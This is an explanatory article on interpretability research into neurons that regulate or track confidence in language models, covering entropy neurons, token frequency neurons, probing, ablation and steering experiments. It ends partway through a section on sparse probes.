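# Confidence and uncertainty neurons in language models, and how to test for mechanisms specific to one kind of uncertainty

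## Neurons, confidence and causal tests in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability may fall almost entirely on one token or spread over thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, have identified individual units that appear to track or control this spread, and have named them after confidence, uncertainty or hallucination.

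Researchers who report uncertainty neurons make different kinds of claims, despite using similar terms. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, reported "dedicated neurons" in the final layer that regulate a model's confidence. This is a causal claim, and "dedicated" adds a claim about what the neurons are for. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "value neurons" whose activity before the response begins can be used to estimate confidence, which requires only a correlation. A neuron can track uncertainty without affecting any output, and it can also alter the output probabilities whether or not the input gave any reason for doubt. Neither finding establishes which kind of uncertainty the neuron is related to.

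### From a text to a probability

Given the text "The capital of Australia is", a language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position on its own. Every component reads the current vector and adds its output to it. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

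A neuron, in the sense used here, is one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP. It has a set of input weights *w*, a bias *b* and a set of output weights *u*. Given a (normalised) stream vector *x*, its activation is

n = σ(w·x + b)

where σ is a nonlinear function that roughly keeps positive sums and flattens negative ones towards zero. The neuron then adds n·u to the stream. So the input weights decide when the neuron is active, and the output weights fix the one direction along which it can push. The activation sets how hard it pushes.

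After the last layer, the network normalises the vector. In the common version, LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. An unembedding matrix then gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum, giving probabilities that add up to one.

Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

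H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

with the sum running over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary held only four tokens, Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%, and the entropy is 0.86 bits, on a scale that runs from 0 (certainty) to 2 (an even split). Now halve all four logits. The probabilities become 58%, 21%, 13% and 8%, and the entropy rises to 1.60 bits. Canberra is still the top answer and the order is the same, but the prediction is much less confident.

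Doubling the number that the final normalisation divides by roughly halves the logits. A last-layer neuron can cause this by adding a long vector in a direction that the unembedding maps to almost zero. Stolfo and colleagues report this mechanism for "entropy neurons".

Entropy usually falls as the probability of the top token rises, but two distributions with the same top probability can have different entropies. If the top token has a probability of 60% and one other token has the remaining 40%, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If forty other tokens share that 40% equally, it is 3.10 bits. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the two separately.

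### Five things called confidence

Output entropy is the easiest of these to compute but the furthest from what most people mean by confidence, because it describes tokens rather than answers. As Liang and colleagues point out, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, yet a model that splits its probability between them has high entropy at the first token. Multiplying the token probabilities of a whole sequence does not solve the problem. As Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Space*, the result depends on the answer's length and wording.

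The probability that an answer is correct is different from the spread of a model's prediction. Liang and colleagues use "confidence" for the model's estimate of that probability and "uncertainty" for the spread. Only confidence can be compared with a ground truth. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% probability are right. Raw output probabilities can be poorly calibrated. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice factual questions and had to divide its logits by 4.1 to bring its probabilities into line with its accuracy. Dividing the logits doesn't change which answer the model ranks highest, so an intervention that raises entropy can improve or ruin calibration without changing any answers.

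Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a score, such as "90 out of 100". In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models, all small by current standards, in three formats: a number, a choice among five verbal labels, and an answer-or-pass decision. The formats barely agreed, with a correlation of at most 0.247 between any two. In the numerical format, 13,121 of 15,000 responses stated 90 or higher, but in 26.8% of those cases the model passed when it had the option. A correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds two in three, and one with a real 90% chance should never pass.

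Hedging is a separate way of expressing uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses one prompt to request a score from 0 to 100 after the answer, and another to request an answer that expresses doubt in words. A neuron that raised the logit of "perhaps" would make a model sound less sure without necessarily changing the probability of the answer that follows.

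Finally, a model can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 1,000 questions twice, the second time with an option to decline and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, though all of them did. The model declined 56.6% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its calibrated confidence was about 77%. Abstention therefore depends on a threshold as well as a level of confidence, and an intervention could change either. It also depends on the prompt's wording. When the researchers set explicit thresholds, the prompt that worked for GPT-4o hardly ever made Google's Gemma 3 27B decline, and they had to search through 20 paraphrases for one that did.

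An effect on one of these five measurements is weak evidence of an effect on the others. In the Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh and colleagues found a pooled correlation of only 0.086 between raw stated confidence and the other signals they recorded. Kumaran and colleagues found that output probabilities and stated confidence each predicted abstention independently in all four models they analysed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that whether stated scores or token probabilities look better can depend on how the comparison is measured, even for identical answers.

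### Where the uncertainty comes from

A model can split its probability evenly between two tokens for different reasons. It may lack the knowledge, as with the birthplace of an obscure footballer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition in which a question lies beyond a model's knowledge boundary if the model gets it wrong when it always picks the most probable token. The question may also be ambiguous, as with "When did the war end?", or two documents in the prompt may give conflicting dates. Finally, the outcome may be random, as in the fair coin toss that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses as an example, where no further information would improve on 50%.

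The entropy is one bit in each case, so entropy alone cannot identify the source of the uncertainty. The right response depends on the source. Missing knowledge calls for a search, an ambiguous question calls for asking what the user meant, and conflicting documents need to be weighed against each other. The coin's uncertainty needs no fix, because 50% is the right answer. Braun and colleagues use a similar division (ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence, plus a general category for doubt with no particular cause) and do not present it as complete.

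The older and better-known division has two parts. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the thing predicted, and more data cannot. The standard mathematics imagines many models, with different parameters θ, that all fit the training data, and splits the total entropy of their averaged prediction:

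H[y|x] = E_θ H[y|x,θ] + I[y;θ|x]

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models, and counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is how much the models' predictions differ, and counts as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose just two models remain. If both give heads a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives heads 100% and the other gives it 0%, the average is still 50% and the total is one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

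Specialists do not agree, however, on how to define epistemic uncertainty, as Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show in *Position* using the case of the two opposed models. Those who define it as disagreement between models call it maximal here, while those who define it by how many models remain plausible put it close to zero, since the data have already ruled out all but two. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven such schools of thought, with conflicting principles.

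The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on the situation. Uncertainty about what an ambiguous question means is irreducible for a system that must answer at once, but reducible for one that can ask the user. In practice, estimates of the two kinds can also be hard to separate. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the two estimates correlated at between 0.8 and 0.999. A defender of the distinction could reply that this shows bad estimators rather than bad concepts, and the critics grant that the two estimates have been useful for well-structured tasks such as classification.

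The formula is hard to apply to language models because it needs a distribution over parameters, whereas a deployed model has one fixed set, which is too large for the usual approximations. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls the two-way split "too crude" because it runs together different stages of text generation. The paper proposes separating uncertainty in the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding procedure that turns probabilities into text. Labels such as "missing knowledge" or "ambiguous question" are more practical than either scheme for testing neurons, because an experimenter can write prompts that vary one of them while holding the others roughly steady.

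### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. It typically takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream and converts it to a yes or no. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information, and may not even have done any computation to produce it.

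The probes of Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the second problem. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much they differed in meaning. They then trained probes to predict, from the model's state at the last token of the prompt, whether a question would draw unusually varied answers. On factual questions, most probes already succeeded one or two layers into the network. However, in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, the early probe did not outperform a classifier trained only on the words of the question. The early probe may therefore have been detecting words that tend to occur in hard questions, rather than whether the model could recall the fact. Deeper in the network, the best probes did outperform the word-based classifier, so the result casts doubt on the early signal but not on probing in general.

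Ablation replaces a unit's activation and records what changes. For a last-layer neuron with activation *n* and output weights *u*, the stream becomes

x′ = x + (r − n)·u

where *r* is the replacement value. In zero ablation *r* is 0. In mean ablation, the method of Stolfo and colleagues, *r* is the neuron's average activation over a sample of text. In resampled ablation *r* is the activation the neuron had on some other input. The choice matters a good deal. Consider a neuron that averages 2.8 and stands at 3.0 on the current input. Zero ablation removes a push of 3.0, including a constant part on which later steps may rely, and the resulting damage may say little about this input. Mean ablation removes only 0.2, which is what sets the input apart from the average. Resampling keeps the activation at a value the neuron does take in practice, but the answer then depends on which other input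 supplied it.

If ablating a neuron changes the model's behaviour, that behaviour depended on the neuron's activation for the inputs tested and the replacement value used. The neuron may also have other functions. If ablation changes nothing, the neuron may still have contributed to the behaviour, since other components may compensate for its loss.

In steering, researchers raise a unit's activation, or add a vector to the residual stream, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues built such a vector for Gemma 3 27B from questions the model had answered correctly. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where the best answer was much more probable than the option to decline, then subtracted the average for 25 where it was only slightly more probable. They scaled the result to 3% of the stream's typical length, multiplied it by factors of up to 2, and added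 or subtracted it on 500 other questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

This is good evidence that the direction can control abstention. It is less clear that the direction represents only confidence, because the researchers chose the two groups partly by how likely the model already was to decline. The vector may therefore include some tendency to decline that is unrelated to confidence. Steering also shows the effect of intervening on a direction, which may differ from how the model uses that direction on its own. And because the vector is added to the whole residual stream, the test doesn't identify which neurons are responsible.

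### Neurons and features

A neuron computes one weighted sum of its inputs, and anything that makes the sum large makes the neuron active. If its input weights align partly with a pattern that marks ambiguous questions and partly with one that marks German legal text, it will respond to both. A researcher who tests it only on questions will see the response to ambiguity and mistake it for a neuron specific to ambiguity.

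The superposition hypothesis, which Liang and colleagues adopt in their framework, gives a reason to expect such overlaps. It holds that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space, and that each activation vector is approximately a combination of a few of these directions. A 768-dimensional space can contain only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If few concepts are active at once, the interference between them stays small, so a network can store many more concepts than it has dimensions. As a result, a single neuron need not correspond to a single concept.

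Researchers try to undo this mixing with auxiliary models. For example, a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's activation vectors from a long list of learned units, here called features, only a few of which are active at any time. A neuron is part of the original network, which uses the neuron's weights every time it runs, whereas a feature is part of an approximate description of the network's activations that can change if the autoencoder is retrained. Features often respond to a narrower range of inputs than neurons do, which makes them easier to name. But removing a feature means subtracting a direction to which many neurons may contribute, so a causal result for an "uncertainty feature" doesn't show that any one neuron has the same effect.

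## The case for dedicated neurons: last-layer neurons that change confidence

The best evidence that individual neurons control a language model's confidence comes from the final MLP layer. Only the last normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after these neurons, whereas neurons in earlier layers can also affect the output through many later components. Researchers can therefore predict from a final-layer neuron's weights how it should change the output, then test the prediction by ablation. For one small group of neurons, the predictions closely match the ablation results, and this is the main argument for calling them dedicated to confidence.

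### Large weights with little effect on the logits

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, described neurons in GPT-2 that had unusually large output weights but barely changed the logits when those weights were projected through the unembedding matrix. They suggested that these neurons act as regularisers by adding a roughly constant bias to the residual stream, but did not connect them with entropy.

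Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made that connection in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, after independently finding the same kind of neuron. They were looking for neurons that respond to the same inputs in several copies of GPT-2, each trained from a different random starting point. Only 1–5% of neurons met their standard. They also searched for important neurons separately, by looking at those with the largest weight norms (the lengths of their weight vectors).

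The reason for looking there is weight decay, a standard part of training that penalises large weights. In simplified form, each training step updates a weight *w* as

w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λw)

where L is the prediction loss, η sets the step size and λ sets the strength of the decay. If a weight has no effect on the loss, ∂L/∂w is zero and the weight shrinks by the same fraction at every step until almost nothing is left. A weight that stays large must therefore reduce the loss by enough to offset the penalty. And a last-layer neuron can reduce the loss only by changing the next-token probabilities, so if its weights are large and its direct effect on the logits is tiny, it must be changing the probabilities in some less obvious way.

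This is a good reason to investigate a neuron but only weak evidence about its function. Most of the high-norm neurons that Gurnee and colleagues examined were "relatively uninteresting" and mainly responded to the beginning of the text. A useful constant bias, as Katz and Belinkov proposed, would also survive weight decay. Some weights may even be left over from an earlier stage of training, which Gurnee and colleagues suggest could explain why they found so many near-duplicate neurons.

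L23.945, a neuron in the last layer of a copy of GPT-2 Medium, had the fifteenth-largest norm and the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at a series of values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As they raised the activation, the divisor in the final normalisation grew sharply and the entropy of the prediction rose, but the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. They called L23.945 an entropy neuron. In the layer before it, they found a neuron whose output weights pointed in almost the opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −0.886), and raising that neuron's activation lowered the entropy. GPT-2 Small contained a similar pair.

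None of the 20 comparison neurons was in the top tenth by weight norm, so other neurons with similarly large weights might have changed the divisor just as much, although the stable ranking is harder to explain by size alone. Gurnee and colleagues raise the more important caution that the model may not use the neuron this way on ordinary text. They also saw cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

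They describe neurons like this as "action" mechanisms and compare them to motor neurons, because these neurons are better described by their effect on the output than by the inputs that activate them. The name "entropy neuron" likewise refers to the neuron's effect rather than to what it detects.

### Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores

The mechanism behind this effect is the subject of *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Stolfo and colleagues began by measuring how evenly a neuron's output weights *u* affect the vocabulary:

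LogitVar(u) = Var_v [ (W_v · u) / (‖W_v‖ ‖u‖) ]

Here W_v is the part of the unembedding matrix that produces the logit of token *v*. The term in brackets is the cosine similarity between W_v and the neuron's output weights, and the variance is over all tokens in the vocabulary. The measure uses variance because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. It only multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. A neuron with a low LogitVar can therefore do little to favour one token over another. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a few neurons combined a low LogitVar with a large norm, and the researchers chose six of these for closer study.

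Such neurons can exist because about a dozen directions in GPT-2's residual stream have almost no effect on any logit. This is surprising, since the unembedding matrix converts a vector with 768 entries into 50,257 logits, more than enough for every direction to have an effect. Stolfo and colleagues found these directions by applying a singular value decomposition to the matrix. The decomposition gives a set of mutually perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector pointing that way. The singular values dropped sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th of the 768, and the six entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively to the directions with near-zero values.

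The researchers call this set of directions an effective null space. In a true null space the effect on the logits would be exactly zero.

A vector in the null space still affects the output because the final normalisation takes the whole stream into account. Divide the stream, after subtracting its mean, into a part *a* that affects the logits and a part *b* that lies in the null space. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and the normalisation divides by a number proportional to

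√(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

Making *b* longer therefore scales down every logit, much like raising the temperature, a setting users can adjust to make a model's output more varied.

Suppose *b* is zero at first and three candidate tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%, with an entropy of 0.44 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). To halve the logits, a neuron must double the divisor. This requires a *b* about 1.7 times as long as *a*, since 1² + 1.7² is roughly 2², so the neuron needs large weights. The logits become 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, and the entropy rises to 0.83 nats, while the top token stays the same.

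The change can also reduce the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss rises from 0.14 to 0.41 if the first token is correct, and falls from 4.14 to 2.41 if the third is. If the correct token is always one of these two, flattening the distribution reduces the average loss when the third token is correct more than about 13% of the time. The sharper distribution gave the third token a probability of less than 2%, so an entropy neuron would lower the loss of a model that is often overconfident in this way.

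The same geometry suggests an explanation for the exceptions that Gurnee and colleagues noticed. In a real model, *b* is not zero to begin with. If a neuron's output opposes the existing *b*, raising the neuron's activation shortens *b* at first, which reduces the divisor and sharpens the prediction.

### Separating the two routes to the output

So far this is a prediction from the weights. To test it, Stolfo and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of an intervention according to the route it takes. They mean-ablated each neuron and measured the change in loss in two ways:

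TE = E | L(x) − L(x′) |

DE = E | L(x) − L_frozen(x′) |

Here *x* is the original final stream, *x′* is the stream after ablation, and E denotes an average over tokens. For the total effect (TE), the normalisation recalculates its divisor from the ablated stream, as it normally would. For the direct effect (DE), the researchers kept the divisor at its original value, so that the neuron could affect the logits only through the unembedding matrix. The quantity 1 − DE/TE estimates the fraction of the effect that depends on the change in the divisor. For example, a total effect of 0.010 and a direct effect of 0.002 give a value of 0.8.

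They chose this ratio over the size of the effect through the normalisation because a large neuron that boosts one particular token would also change the divisor. Its large direct effect would lower its ratio.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects of 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and the direct effect was sometimes a small fraction of the total. Across the last layer, the neurons with the largest share of their output weights in the null space were also those whose effects depended most on the normalisation. The weights therefore predicted the ablation result, which is stronger evidence than either finding alone.

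The researchers found a similar group in LLaMA2 7B, a larger model from Meta. They ablated its last-layer neurons one at a time on 4,000 tokens and measured how much the entropy changed and how often the top token changed. Ablating the neurons that acted through the normalisation could change the entropy considerably but rarely changed the top token.

The mediation analysis uses absolute values, which limits what it can show. A neuron that raised the loss on half of all tokens and lowered it by the same amount on the other half would have a large total effect but no net benefit. The ratio also doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so a neuron with a negligible effect can score highly. The analysis establishes the route by which these neurons act, but not whether they improve the model's confidence, which depends on when they are active and which tokens they help.

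### Neuron 11.2378 and repeated text

To answer that question, Stolfo and colleagues studied one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in layer 11 (the last layer, since numbering starts at 0). They used a variant of mean ablation called clipping, which resets the neuron's activation to its average only when it rises above that average. This removes the neuron's bursts of activity and leaves lower activations unchanged.

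On web text, the neuron's activity slightly increased the loss where the model was already giving the correct token a high probability, but reduced it by much more where the model was confidently wrong. The researchers call this hedging, and it is the same trade-off as in the three-token example. In one case, GPT-2 had just read the token "Mes" and confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy", to make "mesotherapy". Neuron 11.2378 was active at that point and reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same hedging pattern.

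The case study that followed used repeated text, where language models can become extremely confident. The researchers took 100 tokens of web text and repeated them immediately. GPT-2's loss and entropy fell steeply in the second copy, because it could predict each next token by finding where the current token had appeared earlier and copying the token that followed it. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When the researchers clipped the activation of neuron 11.2378 to its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to 70%, making an already confident model much more confident.

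The effect was smaller on natural repetitions. In 1,000 passages that each contained a repeated run of six tokens, clipping the neuron reduced the entropy by up to 20%. The 20% and 70% figures are both maximum reductions relative to the entropy at that point. Entropy is already low on repeated text, so even a 70% reduction is small in absolute terms.

The neurons in this group share a mechanism, but they are active at different times and do not all change confidence in the same direction. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, so their activity on repeated text was making the model slightly more confident. Neuron 11.2870 was strongly active only in the first few tokens of a repetition, where it raised the entropy. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that this is useful because a short match is weak evidence of a longer one. For example, a text that mentions "Mr. Smith" and later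 contains "Mr." may be about to name someone else.

The researchers also looked for what activates the neurons. Models do this kind of copying with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. The researchers disabled one such head in layer 5 by forcing it to attend only to the first token of the text, as attention heads often do when inactive. On repeated text, this reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to roughly 4. Disabling two more induction heads as well brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Disabling other heads from the same layers had little effect.

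The researchers also replaced the first head's output with its average over the repeated half of the text, which removed information about the particular token being copied. The neuron's activation fell only to about 8, which suggests that it responds mostly to a general signal that text is repeating. That signal is not sufficient on its own, because adding the same average output in the first copy had little effect. The researchers did not trace the full circuit. For five of the six neurons, the induction heads contribute little directly, and MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and another attention head may pass the signal on.

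These experiments answer the caution that Gurnee and colleagues raised, at least for one neuron. GPT-2 does use neuron 11.2378 on ordinary text, and the neuron's activity tends to help where the model is overconfident. The experiments also show that copying from context is a major cause of this activity, so it is unclear whether the neuron responds to overconfidence in general or mainly to repetition.

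### Token frequency neurons

A second way to make a prediction less confident is to move it towards the tokens' overall frequencies in the training data, which are the sensible guess for a model that knows nothing about the context. This guess puts "the" far ahead of "mesotherapy". Stolfo and colleagues tested this idea on Pythia 410M, a small model whose training data is public, so they could count the frequencies exactly. The higher the entropy of Pythia's prediction, the closer the prediction tended to be to these frequencies.

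They represented token frequency as a direction in the space of logits. For each token *t*,

v(t) = log p_freq(t) − mean(log p_freq)

Adding a multiple α of this vector to the logits multiplies each token's probability by its frequency raised to the power α, before the softmax makes the total equal one again:

p_new(t) ∝ p_model(t) · p_freq(t)^α

An α of 0.1 doubles a token's probability relative to that of a token one-thousandth as common. A negative α does the reverse. A neuron acting along this direction changes each logit by an amount that depends on how common the token is, whereas an entropy neuron shrinks all the logits together.

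To find such neurons, the researchers adapted the mediation analysis. They ablated a neuron, which changed the logits from *l* to *l′*, and then put back whatever the ablation had removed along the frequency direction:

l̃ = l′ + [ (l·v − l′·v) / ‖v‖² ] v

If restoring this one component undid most of the change in loss, the neuron acted mainly through the frequency direction. The researchers found several such neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M and called them token frequency neurons. They found others in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, where the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of the clearest examples.

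The best-studied example is neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M. On ordinary text, its activity raised the entropy of the model's predictions and brought them closer to the overall token frequencies. It did this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to the model's bias towards common tokens, which on average get more probability than their frequency justifies. Moving predictions towards the true frequencies therefore means lowering the probability of common tokens.

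On repeated text, the same neuron had the opposite effect on entropy. Its activation rose during the second copy, and clipping it increased the entropy, so its activity was making the model more confident. Both effects are possible because the neuron always pushes along a fixed direction, and the effect on entropy depends on the prediction it starts from. "Token frequency" describes what these neurons' output weights do, but their effect on confidence varies with the text, so "confidence regulation" describes them less precisely than it describes entropy neurons.

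The evidence that these neurons matter is also less consistent. In Pythia 1B, ablating them changed the distance from the frequency distribution about as much as ablating entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, ablating entropy neurons had a much larger effect, even on this measure. GPT-2's training data are not public, so the researchers had to estimate the frequencies from a similar collection of web text.

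### How much the mechanism explains

The strongest argument for calling entropy neurons "dedicated" is that they can do almost nothing to the output except change its confidence. A last-layer neuron whose output weights lay entirely in the null space could only change the scale of the logits, whatever inputs activated it. The strength of the argument depends on how close real neurons come to that ideal.

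In GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, the change in the normalisation's divisor accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect. In the Pythia models and Google's Gemma 2B, it accounted for only 30–40%. More than half of the effect in those models came directly through the unembedding matrix, which lets a neuron favour some tokens over others. All these models have neurons with the same signature in their weights, but the case that these neurons only change confidence is much weaker in Pythia and Gemma.

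Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training explain the gap, and they examined one such difference, dropout. Dropout randomly sets some values in the network to zero during training, which encourages the network to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training had included dropout. The version with dropout had smaller singular values in its unembedding matrix, and the difference was greatest for roughly the ten smallest. Dropout therefore seems to enlarge the null space. The researchers infer that it may also encourage entropy neurons to form, but they did not count the neurons in either version.

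They acknowledge that they have no precise definition of confidence, and use entropy and the distance between the model's predictions and token frequencies as rough proxies. They studied next-token prediction on web text and did not test whether the neurons affect how often a model answers questions correctly, the confidence it states or its decisions to abstain. Other components probably help regulate confidence too.

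### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through the final normalisation, they should stop working in a model that has none. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made this testable by removing the normalisation from every size of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation that each LayerNorm divides by with a fixed number close to its average, and fine-tuned the model as they went so that it could adapt. They did this one LayerNorm at a time because removing them all at once ruined the model.

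The resulting models performed almost as well as before. For GPT-2 Medium, the loss on held-out web text was 2.764, compared with 2.739 for a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms. The control matters because fine-tuning alone can change how neurons behave.

Baroni and colleagues selected confidence neurons, another name for entropy neurons, by ranking last-layer neurons on their weight norm divided by their LogitVar. The same three neurons ranked highest in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the model without LayerNorm. Ablating each of them increased the loss in the original, had a clearly weaker effect in the control and had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. Ablating all three in the original reduced the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%.

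The zero result strongly supports the proposed mechanism, although it is almost mathematically necessary. If a neuron writes to directions that the unembedding matrix ignores and the divisor is fixed, its activation cannot affect the logits. The test mainly rules out a second route to the logits that the earlier analysis had missed. The weaker effect in the control also shows that ordinary fine-tuning had already disturbed the mechanism. Baroni and colleagues found that the null space was slightly smaller in the fine-tuned models, and suggest this as a possible cause.

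The experiment shows a weakness in identifying these neurons by their weights. In the model without LayerNorm, the three neurons kept their large norms and low LogitVar but no longer did anything. Fine-tuning lasted only 500 steps, so weight decay would have had little time to shrink weights that had become useless. Even so, a neuron can have the full signature of an entropy neuron without the function, so an intervention is needed to check whether it has that function.

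Removing LayerNorm also made GPT-2 Medium overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. This would be expected if the removal had disabled neurons that normally restrain confidence. But ablating the top three neurons in the original model accounts for only about a quarter of the roughly 12% fall in entropy. Some of the rest may come from weaker entropy neurons, from fine-tuning or from the loss of normalisation in earlier layers.

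The match was closer in GPT-2 Small, where ablating the top three neurons in the control model brought its entropy to about 2.785, the same as in the model without LayerNorm. The losses still differed by about 2%, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that disabling the confidence neurons cannot fully explain the overconfidence.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest version, ablating the top three confidence neurons changed the model's confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. Removing LayerNorm lowered GPT-2 XL's average entropy only slightly, from 2.396 to 2.381, while fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place lowered it more, to 2.358. Neurons with the same signature in their weights can therefore affect confidence differently, even within one family of models.

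### Entropy neurons in question answering

In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) extended the tests from web text to question answering with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Developers often use the entropy of an answer to detect hallucinations, here meaning claims that the documents do not support. Entropy detects them poorly, and Kuleshova and colleagues suspected that entropy neurons were partly responsible.

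They used CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. In three models, they mean-ablated 30 entropy neurons and, for comparison, 50 random neurons from the same layer. Ablating the entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating the random neurons had almost no effect, even though there were more of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the results were similar when they ablated only 10 or 20 entropy neurons.

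They selected the neurons by low LogitVar alone, so some of the 30 may have had norms too small to change the divisor by much. This would have made an effect harder to find, so it does not explain the positive result. A more serious limitation is that the random neurons did not match the entropy neurons in weight norm or typical activation. The comparison therefore shows that the 30 neurons affect entropy more than average neurons do, but not that low LogitVar is the reason.

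Kuleshova and colleagues also found the link to induction heads in this setting. When they ablated the five strongest induction heads on examples where those heads were active, the overall activation of the entropy neurons fell in all three models. Ablating random heads produced a median change near zero. On correct answers, however, removing the induction heads raised the entropy of the prediction overall, because the model could no longer copy from the passage. Induction heads therefore seem to make the model more confident by copying the answer, while also activating entropy neurons that remove some of that confidence. The researchers argue that a correct answer copied from a document can look more uncertain than it should.

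They propose correcting the entropy by multiplying it by a score that is low when the induction heads are active. They evaluated this using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 is chance). On long-form questions answered by Llama 2 13B, the answer's highest token entropy had an AUROC of 0.62, and the corrected score had an AUROC of 0.73.

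The improvement is weak evidence about entropy neurons, however, because the correction doesn't use them. The induction-head score alone reached 0.72. On CoQA, where the researchers showed that ablating entropy neurons lowers entropy, the corrected score was within 0.01 of ordinary average entropy in five of the six models. A more direct test of their explanation would be to ablate the entropy neurons and measure whether entropy then better distinguishes hallucinated answers from correct ones.

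## The case from prediction: neurons whose activity tracks uncertainty

Researchers found entropy neurons by looking at how a neuron's weights could affect the output, and only later asked when those neurons are active. Other researchers start with activity. They pick a label, such as whether an answer is false or a question is ambiguous, and search the network for the few units whose activity predicts it. They then intervene on those units to see whether the model behaves differently.

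This approach can find units in any layer, and its labels can be much closer than output entropy to what people mean by uncertainty. Its weakness is that the units may predict one thing, the label, but change a behaviour that doesn't match it. It is then unclear whether to name the units after the label or the behaviour.

### Choosing neurons with a sparse probe

An ordinary probe gives some weight to every unit it reads, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. A sparse probe gives most of them a weight of exactly zero, so researchers can treat the remaining few as candidates. The usual method is logistic regression with an L1 penalty. For each example *i*, the probe takes the activity of all the neurons, x_i, and computes the probability that the label is "yes":

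p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x_i))

Training then looks for the weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = −Σ_i [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ] + λ Σ_j |θ_j|

where y_i is 1 if the correct label is "yes" and 0 otherwise. The sum over examples measures how badly the probe predicts the labels. The sum over neurons is the penalty, and λ sets its strength.

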